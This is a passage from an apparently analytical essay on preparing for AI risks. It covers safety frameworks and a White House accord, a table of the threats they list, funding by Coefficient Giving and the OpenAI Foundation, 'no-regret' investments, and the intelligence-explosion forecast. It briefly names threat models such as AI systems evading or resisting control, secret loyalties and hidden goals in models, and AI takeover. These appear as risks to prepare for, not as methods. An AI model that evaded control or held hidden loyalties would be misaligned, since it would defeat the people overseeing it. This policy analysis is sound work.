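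The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard, it doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards. A thorough alignment audit might find a secret loyalty in a model, but the four layers don't require anyone to look for one. The board committee may restrain a chief executive who doesn't control the board, but it has no power over a president who wants to misuse the government's own AI.

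The table shows which threats these rules list for assessment. A dash means the rules don't list the threat, although a danger they do list, such as a cyberattack, could still lead to it.

| Rules | Rogue AGI | Misuse | Seizure of power | Societal collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks (2025) | Self-improvement; in Google DeepMind's, resistance to control | Weapons and cyberattacks | – | – |
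| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | – | – |
| California's law | Systems that evade control | Weapons of mass destruction | – | – |
| White House accord | Alignment and unintended hacking | Biological, chemical and cyber threats | – | – |

Most of these rules govern how companies build and test AI, so they make misuse and rogue AGI less likely but don't prepare anyone to withstand them. They also leave the two right-hand columns to constitutional law, electricity regulators and disaster agencies, which predate advanced AI and may not have planned for it.

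The American government may soon take a wider view of AI's risks. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It will consult public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report should appear by about the beginning of February 2027. It could easily cover blackouts, but a group of the president's own officials is unlikely to propose checks on him.

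### Where the money goes

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, and then to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. These figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

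Most of the AI safety money goes to technical research, security and training new people. The largest grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Of the programmes described in the post, biosecurity is the closest to defensive preparation. Coefficient Giving justified its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals partly by the danger that AI will help people make new biological weapons and partly by the danger from AI systems themselves. It therefore counts one defence against two threats, in line with the formula.

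The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, may become even larger. Its stake was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It has pledged $25 billion over the longer term, but this covers medical research as well as resilience.

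Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. In his post *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. He said the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants and would start with biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In biology, he wants defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and clean indoor air. In cybersecurity, he wants to help organisations that can't afford to protect themselves. As of 1 October 2026, the foundation still listed his post as the programme's latest news.

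Less money is aimed at preventing societal collapse. The Hewlett Foundation's new programme will spend $100 million over five years on several security problems, including threats to power grids, water supplies and hospitals (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation has also committed at least $250 million to help workers and economies disrupted by AI (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*, 2026). Part of that will fund better measurement of AI's economic effects and ideas for sharing the gains widely, which could help against slow erosion.

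Neither Coefficient Giving's September post nor Zaremba's plan mentions people seizing power. Some of their grants may help anyway, since work on hidden goals is also relevant to secret loyalties. But setting rules about who commands an automated army is a different kind of work, which better alignment research does not help. The OpenAI Foundation is also in an awkward position, since its wealth depends on the success of a company whose executives such work would restrain.

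The gap looks real, but a funder should be cautious about filling it. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, yet advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is new and badly executed plans could backfire. It also says nobody yet knows what works, since so few people have tried anything. This favours funding several small, reversible projects, such as model clauses for military contracts or a trial of audits, before making any very large grant. Money may not be the scarcest resource, since Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by a shortage of staff time.

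### Investments that pay off without AI

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* raises the question of which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today, whether or not a new risk appears. A measure passes this test only if its other benefits exceed its cost when the probabilities of all four AI threats are set to zero, which is stricter than setting only the probability of rogue AGI to zero.

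Suppose a group of schools can buy air filters for $10 million, and fewer colds and less flu would save it $12 million in staff absence. It should buy the filters even if AI never causes any harm. Now suppose a stock of protective masks also costs $10 million but saves only $4 million in ordinary years. It fails the test. If the masks would save $300 million in an AI-assisted pandemic, they are still worth buying when the chance of such a pandemic over the life of the stock is above

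$6 million / $300 million = 2 per cent.

No-regret investments are attractive when people can't agree on the odds. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that experts hold strong, conflicting views about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be, so governments should make resilience the central goal of AI policy. A minister who expects superintelligence and one who expects only modest progress in AI can both support hospital generators and software updates.

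The name "no-regret" is an overstatement, though, because money spent on generators can't be spent on anything else. A government that bought only no-regret measures would also get the defences it should have had anyway, but none against dangers that only AI creates. Searching models for secret loyalties would fail the test, and so would planning to disconnect a data centre full of hostile agents. The case for those measures has to rest on the probability of the threat. The no-regret test works best for choosing what to buy first and for keeping arguments about AI from delaying ordinary repairs.

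### What has to come before an intelligence explosion

Some preparation can wait until AI makes it cheaper. If AI will cut the cost of rewriting a hospital's software from $10 million to $1 million in three years, waiting saves $9 million. The hospital should pay now only if the old software exposes it to more than $3 million a year in expected losses. Other preparation gets harder with time, and a planner who treats both kinds alike will postpone work that should start now.

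In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the work AI can do with the same computing power is growing about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If both trends lasted until AI research effort matched the human total, they argue, a century's worth of technological progress could follow in less than ten years.

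To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the past century squeezed into a decade. Three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The danger is that weapons would arrive ten times as fast while people still needed to sleep and legislatures still met on their usual timetable.

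MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against relying on alignment alone to solve all the other problems. Some of those problems may arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and a new kind of biological weapon is an obvious candidate. Other problems have solutions that work only if people adopt them in advance, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions. They also list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate challenge from takeover by AI.

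An agreement to share power needs to be made while it is still uncertain who will lead. If two countries have an equal chance of winning a race to superintelligence, each expects half the prize on average, and both may prefer a treaty that guarantees each of them half. Once one country is 95 per cent sure of winning, signing the same treaty would mean giving up an expected 45 per cent of the prize, so it would sign only out of principle or fear.

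They suggest six kinds of work that can be done today. The one most relevant to a seizure of power is to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep advanced AI available to many parties. The others are to make sure the people with the most influence over AI are competent and accountable, to build AI tools that improve collective decisions, to remove rules that needlessly prevent governments from using AI, to design institutions for new questions such as property in space, and to help more people understand what may be coming. Spreading data centres changes who has AI, so it isn't defensive preparation in the strict sense, but building better tools for courts and legislatures would be.

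The forecast of a century of progress in a decade could easily be wrong. It extends recent trends a long way, and factories, clinical trials and voters may slow progress more than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would reject it. But much of the advice would still apply if progress were slower, because a constitutional amendment can take ten years even when nothing else is changing.

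Planners can account for timing by multiplying each measure's benefit by the share of the risk that still lies ahead when the measure is ready. If the worked example covers ten years and the risk is spread evenly over them, a licensed project that takes four years to set up would miss 40 per cent of the risk, so its benefit would fall from 0.0042 to 0.0025. Backup food and power that are ready after one year would keep 90 per cent of their 0.0028 benefit, which is also 0.0025, so the project would no longer have the larger benefit. The project would lose less if most of the danger from a rogue AGI came late in the decade, so planners should make this adjustment for each threat separately.

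Urgent work can crowd out slower work. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay giving the personal views of OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a wave of serious flaws that AI had found in the internet's core software. Some people were calling it "Black October", and engineers were hurrying to fix the flaws before attackers could use them. Ball expects other dangerous abilities to follow, each with its own emergency, and the emergencies to overlap. A government can't ignore a flaw that criminals may exploit next week, but it can give the slower work its own staff and budget, so that the people drafting rules for military AI don't spend every month helping with software repairs.
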